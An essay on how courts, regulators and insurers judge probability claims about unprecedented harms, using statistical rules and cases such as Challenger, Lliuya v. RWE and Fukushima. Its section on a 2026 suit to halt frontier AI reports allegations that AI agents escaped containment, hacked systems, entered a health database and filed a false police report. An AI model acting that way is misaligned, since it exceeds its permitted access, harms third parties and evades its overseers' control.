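# Justifying probability claims about unprecedented harms to courts, regulators and insurers

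## What a probability means when nothing like it has happened

An unprecedented harm has no past cases to count. Examples include the failure of a newly designed machine, an injury from a chemical not yet sold, a pandemic from a pathogen not yet identified, and a catastrophe caused by an AI system. People still assign probabilities to such events and ask institutions to act on those probabilities.

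Courts, regulators and insurers need to know different things about a risk. A court asks whether someone has proved a claim to the legal standard. A regulator asks whether the risk justifies a rule, given what the rule will cost. An insurer asks whether it can set a price for the risk and still be in business after paying for the loss. A probability that is good enough for one may be useless to another. For example, an insurer can make money covering a 1-in-50 chance of fire, but no court would accept that probability as proof that there will be a fire.

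### Frequencies and credences

The most familiar probabilities are measured frequencies. An analyst takes the past cases they consider comparable, called the reference class, and divides the number that ended in harm by the total. The result is the base rate of harm.

Frequencies are a poor way to define the probability of a single event. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out. Some defenders of the frequency view accepted that single events have no meaningful probability. The mathematician Richard von Mises, for example, held that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person. On that view, nobody can state a probability for the first accident of a new kind of reactor, which is a problem for the regulator deciding whether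 to license the reactor.

A probability can instead express a degree of belief, called a credence. Credences are usually made precise with bets. Your credence in an event is p if $p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 1 in 1,000 in a meltdown this year thinks $1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1,000 if one happens.

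A person's credences have to be consistent with one another. Suppose an engineer gives a 10% probability that a machine will first fail in its first year, 10% that it will first fail in its second, and only 15% that it will fail within two years. If a ticket on each outcome pays $1, a bettor can sell the engineer the two single-year tickets for 20 cents, buy the two-year ticket for 15, and keep 5 cents whatever the machine does. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. But a person can be consistent while believing almost anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the most permissive version of the theory allows states of mind "that we would normally call crazy". An outsider therefore needs some further reason to trust a credence, such as the evidence behind it or the expert's calibration, which is how closely the expert's stated probabilities match how often the events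 occur.

### How the reference class changes the answer

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven crew members. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman examined what people had believed about the risk beforehand.

NASA's range safety officer had counted earlier rocket flights to estimate the reliability of solid-fuel boosters: 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought this class too broad, because it included the first few flights of each rocket, when engineers are still finding the design errors. For mature rockets he suggested 1 in 50. With special care over parts and inspection, the rate might fall below 1 in 100, though he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. (The Shuttle had two boosters, so each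 figure doubles.)

NASA's managers put the risk of losing the vehicle at 1 in 100,000, which means expecting to lose one Shuttle in 300 years of daily flights. They defended this figure by arguing that the rockets in the count were the wrong reference class, because those rockets carried no people and the Shuttle did. The argument has some merit in principle, since engineers do take more care with crewed vehicles, but it removes most of the data without replacing it. The managers wrote that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

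One could just as well have classed the Shuttle as a new rocket. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, examined nineteen launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. About 28% of their first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all their launches. Failing to reach orbit differs from killing a crew, so the figures don't transfer directly. Still, the plausible classes give failure rates from below 1 in 100 to above 1 in 4, and each rate is calculated correctly. The Shuttle went on to lose two vehicles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

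The parties disagreed about which cases were similar enough to compare, and counting cannot settle that. The problem is harder with an unprecedented harm, because the class of cases that fits best contains no harms. The analyst can either widen the class until it contains some and defend the added cases as similar enough, or keep it narrow and reason from a count of zero.

### What a clean record proves

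Suppose that each of n trials has the same unknown probability p of ending in harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Now ask how large p could be before a clean run became a 1-in-20 surprise:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For a thousand trials, the bound is about 0.3%. The "95%" describes the method. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. The bound is therefore the rate p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logs gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n.

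In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule. Some surgeons were reporting zero deaths from new keyhole operations as though the risk were zero. Drug-safety staff also use the rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial.

The rule gives a ceiling. Someone who must decide about the next trial may want a single best figure, and for that there is an older formula. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation), began from complete ignorance, with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Each clean trial then counts against the higher values. Averaging p over what remains gives the probability that the next trial fails:

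∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

After 1,000 trials without harm, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%, that the next trial will cause harm. Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow.

The formula's weak point is that it starts from ignorance. With no trials at all, it puts the chance of harm at one half, which hardly anyone believes of a new medicine. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much this matters with a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior (a credence held before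 the data come in) that centres on the old agent's rate and gives a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%.

| Reading of "none in 167" | Risk of a serious reaction |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 |
| Winkler and colleagues' prior, next patient | 0.022% |
| Winkler and colleagues' prior, 95% upper bound | 0.11% |
| Rule of succession, next patient | 0.59% |
| Rule of three, 95% upper bound | 1.8% |

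The old agent's rate of 0.15% falls in the middle of the table, so one analyst can conclude from the same 167 patients that the new agent is almost certainly safer, and another that it might be twelve times as dangerous. With the rule of three alone, it would take about 2,000 patients without a failure to lower the upper bound to the old agent's rate. When the data contain no failures, the answer depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand, so an institution that wants to test the answer has to examine those beliefs.

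Every year without a harm should lower the estimate of its probability, but only slowly and never to zero. Many people treat a clean record as stronger evidence than that. Geer (2015), writing on computer security, voices the public's reply to warnings of a digital Pearl Harbor, which is that if it were all that likely "it would have happened by now".

The Shuttle had 24 clean flights before Challenger. By the rule of three, those flights could exclude only a risk above roughly 1 in 8. Benjamin and colleagues report that NASA later applied its risk model retrospectively, using everything engineers had learned by then, and estimated about a 1-in-12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights. A vehicle with a 1-in-12 risk on each flight would still complete 24 flights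 safely about one time in eight. The 1-in-12 estimate comes from a model shaped by hindsight, but the clean record gave no grounds for ruling it out.

What counts as a clean record also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no adverse effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Feynman found a worse problem in how some at NASA wanted to count failures in the Shuttle's main engines. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but some at NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

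### When the future does not resemble the past

Both rules work only if future trials resemble past ones. Laplace wrote that if we change the coin at every throw, the past can shed no light on the future.

New technologies change often, so a past record may not apply to the current version. A software company that ships a new version every month, for example, has a record for last month's product. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and total risk rose by about 80% according to the backward-looking model. Conditions change too. Engineers already knew that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, so a run of warm launches was poor evidence about a cold one. A thousand tests of one unit under one set of conditions are also weaker evidence than a thousand independent trials if every test misses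 the same flaw.

People also change, partly because of a clean safety record. Feynman noticed that NASA's flight reviews gradually became less strict because officials assumed that a risk they had flown with before was acceptable to fly with again. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

Early failures can also overstate later risk, as with rockets, which improve as their builders find the faults. Cross and Vesely observe in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk analysts typically model the mature vehicle, and that new vehicles have failed far more often in their early flights than the analysts predicted.

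Knowing how something works can justify a probability far from what the count of past events supports. Laplace wrote that the odds in his sunrise bet are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons, though his critics tend to leave that sentence out. Most serious estimates of unprecedented harm are likewise based on mechanism, so they are subject to model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or model behind the estimate is wrong.

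### Likelihood, severity and support

In disputes about unprecedented harm, people often treat three questions as one: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how well supported the estimate is.

Governments routinely separate likelihood from severity. For the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard, then scored it from 1 to 5 for likelihood over the next five years and again for impact. They do this even when the exact event has no precedent. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a pandemic from a pathogen not yet known among the UK's most significant risks.

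Support is harder to see, because two identical estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Two doctors might both put the new contrast agent's risk at 0.15%, one as firmly as if the estimate came from 28 patients, the weight of the prior that Winkler and colleagues used, and the other as if it came from 5,000. After 167 patients without harm, the first doctor should lower the estimate to 0.022%, while the second should lower it only to 0.145%. Before the trial, they would have accepted the same bets on the next patient but disagreed about whether the trial was worth running.

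Both sides argue badly when they confuse how likely a harm is, how well supported the estimate is, and how severe the harm would be. Calling a harm speculative challenges the support for an estimate, but the harm may still be likely. A lawyer who shows only that a disaster would be enormous has not shown the court that it is likely. Severity still matters a great deal to an insurer, even when the average loss stays the same. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion and a certain loss of $10 million both cost $10 million on average, but most large insurers would survive losing $10 million, while losing $10 billion could bankrupt some of them.

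### Why these institutions are sceptical

Most warnings about very rare harms are false alarms, even when the method behind them is excellent. Winkler and colleagues became interested in zero counts because of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test caught 99.9% of cases. They estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. About nineteen in twenty such alarms would therefore be wrong. A regulator that wrote a rule after every such alarm would write mostly needless rules, but ignoring the alarms would also be a mistake, because the positive test raised the probability of the disorder more than 13,000-fold.

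Experts' own interests can also bias their estimates. For the Shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected failure estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from NASA's engineers and 1 in 100,000 from the managers above them. An independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. The managers, who had a programme to defend, gave the lowest figure. In court, the bias runs the other way when a claimant pays an expert to find the danger large. The remedy is to ask what each figure is based on. For the Shuttle as a whole, that information was available before the accident. In 1982 one contractor used engineering judgement to put the risk of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another analyst drew more on failure data and got about 1 in 35.

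Very small probabilities are also nearly impossible to check. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 flights without a failure to support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. An expert who gives such a figure, or who predicts a catastrophe without giving a date, is unlikely to be proved wrong within a career. Feynman argued that when a risk is larger than claimed, near failures tend to reveal it early, and NASA had already seen several.

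## How courts judge a harm that has not occurred

Most civil cases concern harm that has already happened, and the court decides who caused it and what they owe. Someone who fears a future harm usually wants an order that makes the other side stop, or pay for protection against the harm. In a US federal court, that person must have a right to sue over the risk, present experts whom the judge will allow to testify, meet the standard of proof, and show that the harm is likely enough and soon enough to justify an order. Courts elsewhere apply most of the same requirements under other names.

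### The right to sue over a risk

A US federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The injury may be in the future, and judges have long disagreed about how probable it has to be.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Their work involved talking to people the government was likely to watch, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. An appeals court held that an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception gave them standing to sue. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that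 is too speculative.

The majority listed five things that would all have to happen before the harm could occur: the government would have to target the claimants' contacts, choose this law over its other powers, win approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting something, and catch the claimants' own conversations. Requiring several steps lowers a probability quickly. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. But the claimants had many contacts and spoke to them often, so there were many opportunities for all five to happen. The majority gave no figure for the probability of interception. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought interception was about as likely as most of the future events that common sense predicts.

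The harm does not have to be certain. The Court acknowledged in a footnote in *Clapper* that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk", and it has since treated such a risk as enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it added that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction but not, on its own, a claim for damages.

Seven years before *Clapper*, the federal appeals court in Washington had accepted a very small risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed farmers and others to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued on behalf of its members, who would be exposed to more ultraviolet light. The court first dismissed the case for lack of standing, then changed its mind on rehearing. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) it took a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000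 that the rule would give any one person skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges expected two to four of them to develop cancer because of the rule, and that was enough. (The group then lost on other grounds.)

This reasoning works only when the members' risks are independent. If each of half a million members independently runs a 1-in-200,000 risk of falling ill, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If a single disaster instead had a 1-in-200,000 chance of killing all of them, the expected number of victims would be the same, but the chance that anyone died would be only 1 in 200,000. A large membership therefore greatly strengthens a claim about pollution but not one about a single catastrophe.

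In *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a case about tyre-pressure warnings, the same appeals court worried that almost any rule slightly raises some risk for some member of a large group. It asked for both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase was included. In the same year the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gases, writing that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". Massachusetts had already lost some coastline, and it received special consideration as a state. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a private claimant's case that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, because the claimant had only a speculative fear. The severity of a possible harm can therefore help a claimant, but judges have not said by how much.

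### Which experts the court will hear

With no past cases to count, a claimant depends heavily on experts, and a US judge can stop an expert from testifying. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed birth defects on a morning-sickness drug. The Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may reject an opinion when only the expert's own word connects it to the data.

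A forecaster of unprecedented harm cannot give the court an error rate. Each new kind of machine has only one first accident, so nobody knows how often a method predicts such accidents correctly. Judges may apply the *Daubert* factors flexibly, so the expert can offer substitutes, such as tests of the model's separate parts or a record of calibration on events that do occur.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, became stricter in December 2023. The party calling the expert must now show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule's drafters complained that many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury. The last requirement matters most for probabilities. An engineer might have a sound basis for testifying that a valve can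 fail in a certain way but not for putting the chance at 10%.

State courts have their own rules. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental-implant company claimed that a botched clinical study had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in future profits. Its expert compared the company with the largest firms in the industry, arguing that it was just as innovative. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate as speculation. The company had never earned anything like those profits, so the whole estimate depended on the reference class, and the expert could not justify his choice.

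Strict screening of expert testimony keeps out some bad science, but it also favors defendants. The person who fears the harm has to prove it, so if the court excludes the experts on both sides, the defendant wins.

### Proving a risk

In most civil cases in the United States and England, a claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, and the court then treats it as true. A claimant who shows a 60% probability that a lorry driver ran a red light therefore receives full damages, while one who shows a 40% probability receives nothing.

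The rule needs adjusting for future events. In *Davies v Taylor*, an English case of the 1970s, the House of Lords had to decide what a widow had lost by the death of her husband, whom she had already left. The answer depended on whether they would have got back together. Lord Reid said that "you cannot prove that a future event will happen" and that a court can only evaluate the chance.

There are therefore two probabilities to keep apart: the size of the risk, and how sure the court is of that size. Suppose a claimant says that a dam has a 3% chance of failing within ten years. The claimant does not have to prove that the dam will probably fail. The claimant has to persuade the court that the 3% figure is probably right, and the court must then decide whether 3% is enough for the remedy. A claimant can prove a small risk beyond all doubt and still lose at that second stage. (When a disease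 has already appeared and the question is what caused it, some US courts do turn the standard of proof into a number, by asking whether the exposure more than doubled the risk.)

German civil courts require more certainty about the facts than English courts do. The judge must have no reasonable doubt about them, though some doubt may remain possible. The same evidence about the dam could therefore be enough to establish the facts in London but not in Hamburg, even before either court considers whether a 3% risk is large.

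### When a court will order someone to stop

US courts can grant a preliminary injunction, an order to stop an activity while a case is still going on. The Supreme Court set the test for granting one in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups said that the US Navy's use of sonar off California harmed whales. The Navy replied that nobody had documented an injury to a marine mammal in forty years of training there. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm when the claimants' legal case was strong. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, and that the judge must also weigh the claimant's chance of winning, the hardship to each side and the public interest. It decided against the groups mainly because of the Navy's need to train.

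Another approach weighs probability against severity. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote it as a formula. A judge should grant the preliminary injunction if

P × H(claimant) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

Here P is the probability that the claimant will win the case, H(claimant) is the irreparable harm the claimant will suffer without the order, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm the order will do to the defendant. If the claimant's harm is itself uncertain, one can replace it with its probability multiplied by its size. For example, suppose a factory has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of damage before trial, the claimant has a 60% chance of winning, and the order would cost the factory $1 million. The claimant's expected harm is 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, so the left side is 0.6 × $1 million, or $600,000. The right side is 0.4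 × $1 million, or $400,000, so the formula favours the order. Under *Winter*, a court would probably refuse the order, because a harm with a 2% chance is not likely.

The formula's obvious weakness is that anyone who alleges a large enough disaster can make the left side exceed the right, however poor the evidence. If the harm is human extinction, almost any probability above zero is enough. Requiring a minimum likelihood protects courts from this, but it also excludes some severe and well-supported risks.

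Legislators can lower the probability of harm that a court requires before it acts. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping iron-ore waste into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had turned up in the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. The appeals court said it could not find that harm to health was more likely than not. It still ordered the company to end the pollution, because the federal water statute covered discharges that endangered health, and proving danger requires less than proving injury. Because the harm was uncertain, however, the judges refused to close the plant at once and gave the company reasonable time to change its methods.

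### Lliuya v. RWE: a 1% chance of a flood

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide whose house in Huaraz, Peru, stands below the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped to melt the glaciers, swell the lake and put his house at risk of a sudden flood. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he asked RWE to pay a share of the cost of protection equal to its share of industrial emissions, which was 0.38%, or about €17,000.

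The Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed the claim on 28 May 2025, but it agreed with the claimant on most of the legal questions. Under German law, property owners can demand that someone who threatens their property remove the threat or pay for its removal. The judges held that a large emitter could owe this duty to the owner of a house in Peru, that RWE could have known of the danger since the mid-1960s, and that its permits were no defence. They also rejected RWE's argument that its 0.38% share of emissions was too small to matter, because that share should be compared with those of other emitters.

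He lost because the court found damage "highly unlikely" and saw no imminent threat. Court-appointed experts, who had studied the site in the Andes, put the chance of water from the lake reaching the house at about 1% over 30 years. The court had chosen 30 years as the longest period over which a feared event could still count as connected to the lawsuit.

The two sides disagreed about the reference class. Lliuya's side wanted a statistical estimate based on the wider region, multiplied by a "climate factor" of 2 to 4 because warming makes mountainsides less stable. The court preferred an analysis of this lake, these slopes and the path to this house. The judges accepted the experts' view that local conditions should decide the matter, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE*, which translates the court's press release. They thought the experts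 had already allowed for climate change, so the factor would count it twice. The factor would raise the experts' 1% estimate to between 2% and 4%, and the judges added that anything under 5% would still be too low.

The regional class includes lakes with different dams and slopes, while Palcacocha's own record is very sparse. The lake burst in December 1941, destroying much of Huaraz and killing well over a thousand people, and nothing comparable happened in the next 83 years. Under Laplace's rule, extended from one trial to many, the chance of at least one harm in the next m trials after n trials without harm is m/(n + m + 1). If each year counts as a trial, the chance of a comparable flood in the next 30 years is 30/(83 + 30 + 1) = 30/114, or about 26%.

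The 26% figure is unsuitable as a forecast because engineers drained and dammed the lake after 1941, and the melting glacier has since refilled it. But the gap between 26% and 1% comes entirely from the experts' understanding of the site, so the 1% estimate is only as good as that understanding. If there were a 5% chance that their model was badly wrong, and the cruder 26% applied in that case, the combined probability would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 26%, or about 2.3%. This modest allowance for model uncertainty would have had about the same effect as the lower end of the climate factor that the court refused.

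Columbia Law School reports that critics have called the decision too restrictive. They have a point about the 5% remark, because whether 5% is low depends on the harm. Few people would live below a dam with a 5% chance of drowning them. Under German police law, the worse the threatened harm, the less probable it has to be before officials may act.

The court had a second reason, which makes the result easier to defend. Its experts expected that floodwater at the house would be only a few centimetres deep and would move too slowly to endanger the structure. On those facts, Lliuya would have had a weak case at almost any probability of a flood. The judges were also deciding about only one house. A city government weighing the same flood would have to count the tens of thousands of people who live in the lake's path, many of them in more exposed places.

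Lliuya lost because the court found too little danger. Attribution research could not have changed the outcome, because it helps to show who caused a danger by estimating how much a given emitter, or warming as a whole, has contributed to it. The court allowed no further appeal.

### Fukushima: a warning that was reliable enough, and then was not

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The courts then had to judge a probability claim and decide whether people should have acted on it before the disaster.

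The claim came from a July 2002 assessment by a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. It covered the Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another off Japan's east coast. The scientists counted three large tsunami earthquakes along the trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years, which gives a 20% chance of another within 30 years. None of the three was off Fukushima, but the scientists treated the trench as a single reference class and assumed that such an earthquake could strike anywhere along it. For any particular stretch, the chance came to about 6% in 30 years.

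In 2008 engineers working for the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), applied this assessment to the site and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's managers asked a civil-engineering society to study the question further and did not build new defences.

Sceptics of the assessment argued that the seabed off Fukushima differed from the areas where the earthquakes had occurred. The historical record could not settle this because, by the rule of three, 400 years without such an earthquake there exclude only rates above 1 in 133 a year, which is also the rate for the entire trench. The Headquarters rated the reliability of its own assessment of this area C, on a scale from A to D.

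Japanese courts considered the warning in several cases.

| Ruling | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Were three former executives guilty of criminal negligence? | No |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Was the state liable for failing to make TEPCO act? | No |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Did former directors owe TEPCO for the losses? | Yes, 13.3 trillion yen |
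| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Should that order stand? | No |

The courts disagreed most sharply in the case that shareholders brought on TEPCO's behalf, asking its former directors to repay what the accident had cost the company. In 2022 the District Court found that the 2002 assessment, produced by an official body of specialists, had enough scientific support to require action. It held that the directors did not have to be sure the assessment was right before taking sensible precautions. The court thought they could have made the main buildings and equipment rooms watertight in time, and that this might have prevented the disaster. It ordered four former directors to pay 13.3 trillion yen, then almost $100 billion. In June 2025 the High Court cancelled the order, holding that the assessment had not given the directors sufficient reason to foresee such a tsunami.

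The criminal judges had also doubted, in their 2019 ruling, that the assessment could be "considered objectively reliable", according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The High Court rejected an appeal in 2023. In March 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of two executives; the third had died. A criminal court needs much stronger proof than a civil one, so an acquittal doesn't show that the directors behaved reasonably.

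How reliable the warning had to be also depended on what the courts thought the directors should have done. The 2019 judges believed that only shutting the plant down would certainly have prevented the accident, so they looked for evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown. The District Court in 2022 considered watertight doors. A 6% chance from a C-grade assessment could easily justify installing the doors, but whether it justified closing a large power station was debatable.

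CNIC sees the 2025 rulings as following the Supreme Court's decision of June 2022. But the majority in 2022 based its decision mainly on a different point, that a sea wall designed for the estimated tsunami would probably have failed to stop the real one, which came from a much larger earthquake and from another direction. That reasoning is compatible with the view that the assessment deserved a response.

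The accident does not prove that the assessment was right, because the scientists had expected an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 and the actual one was magnitude 9. The High Court was entitled to guard against hindsight. Still, a government body had identified the hazard, the company's own engineers had calculated its height, and a partial remedy was affordable. The District Court asked whether the warning was good enough to justify a particular precaution, which fits those facts better than asking whether it was reliable in general. The shareholders said they would take the case to the Supreme Court.

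### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four US nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the nonprofits want to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from independently doing research to build more capable ones.

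Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with harms that have allegedly occurred. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. Other agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

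The predicted harms are far more severe than the past incidents: AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, and the death of everyone on Earth. The past incidents are much easier to prove. Hetzscholdt notes that OpenAI acknowledged the July escape and that outside researchers investigated parts of it, but he considers the claims about existential threats speculative.

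The incidents don't match the main remedy very well, because existing models caused them and a freeze on more capable models would leave the existing ones in use. To justify the freeze, the nonprofits have to use the incidents as evidence of what stronger systems will do. An intrusion into a database is a long way from human extinction, and a court would want to know what has to happen in between, just as the Supreme Court examined the steps leading to the alleged harm in *Clapper*.

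To fill that gap, the complaint relies on statements by the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI's future had about a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". The complaint also quotes Elon Musk of SpaceX on "civilization destruction", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on keeping control of superintelligence.

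Courts normally restrict the use of out-of-court statements, but a claimant can generally use a party's own statements against it. The warnings are strong evidence that the companies knew of the danger, so the companies would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The speakers also know the technology well and, unlike NASA's managers with the Shuttle, have given alarming estimates despite commercial reasons to play down the risks.

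The warnings are weaker evidence of how likely the harm is. Amodei's 25% is a credence with no published calculation behind it. "Really, really badly" could cover many outcomes, and the figure is not tied to a date and does not separate Anthropic's contribution from anyone else's. Altman spoke before OpenAI existed, so the company can argue that he was not speaking for it. Executives may also have reasons to exaggerate, since warning that a product is powerful helps advertise it. The complaint also cites Anthropic's share-offering documents, which warn that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, and this warning describes the size of the loss, not its probability.

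A judge could exclude a 25% figure that a paid expert offered without a method. A defendant's own statement can avoid that screening, but the court still has to decide how much weight to give it. The judges in Hamm trusted the estimate but found it too small, whereas the figure here is large and the parties will argue about what supports it.

The nonprofits sued in state court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an injunction only if they have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, holding that an organisation cannot create federal standing through its own spending. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme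 Court accepted staff time that a doctors' group had spent responding to an insurer's policy as a qualifying loss. The nonprofits may well be able to establish standing, which the claimants in *Clapper* could not.

The nonprofits must then show that the conduct is unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including AI systems improving themselves and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the public's health or its use of property. A judge might restrain the practices behind the known incidents, for instance by ordering better containment during tests. An order stopping five companies from building better models would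 be far more drastic. It would impose enormous costs, and because developers who are not defendants could carry on, the nonprofits would find it harder to show how much the order would reduce the danger.

Hetzscholdt adds that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can fully predict how a new medicine will behave either, but regulators allow medicines because companies test and monitor them. The nonprofits answer that no reliable method of controlling AI exists, which is a factual claim on which both sides could call experts.

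Lawyers doubted that such a suit could succeed before these groups filed theirs, as the Law360 headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast" suggests. State governments are trying a less ambitious approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to children and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

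In the San Francisco case, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled.

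## How regulators act on new chemicals before harm is proven

A regulator can restrict a chemical before it has hurt anyone, provided the law allows the regulator to act on a risk. The regulator first needs an estimate of how toxic the chemical is, which for a new chemical usually comes from animal tests.

### Estimating toxicity without human cases

Toxicologists give groups of rats or mice different daily doses, leave one group unexposed, and compare the animals' organs, growth and offspring. They look for the highest dose at which they observe no harmful effect. Suppose it is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Regulators then divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

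10 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.1 mg/kg/day

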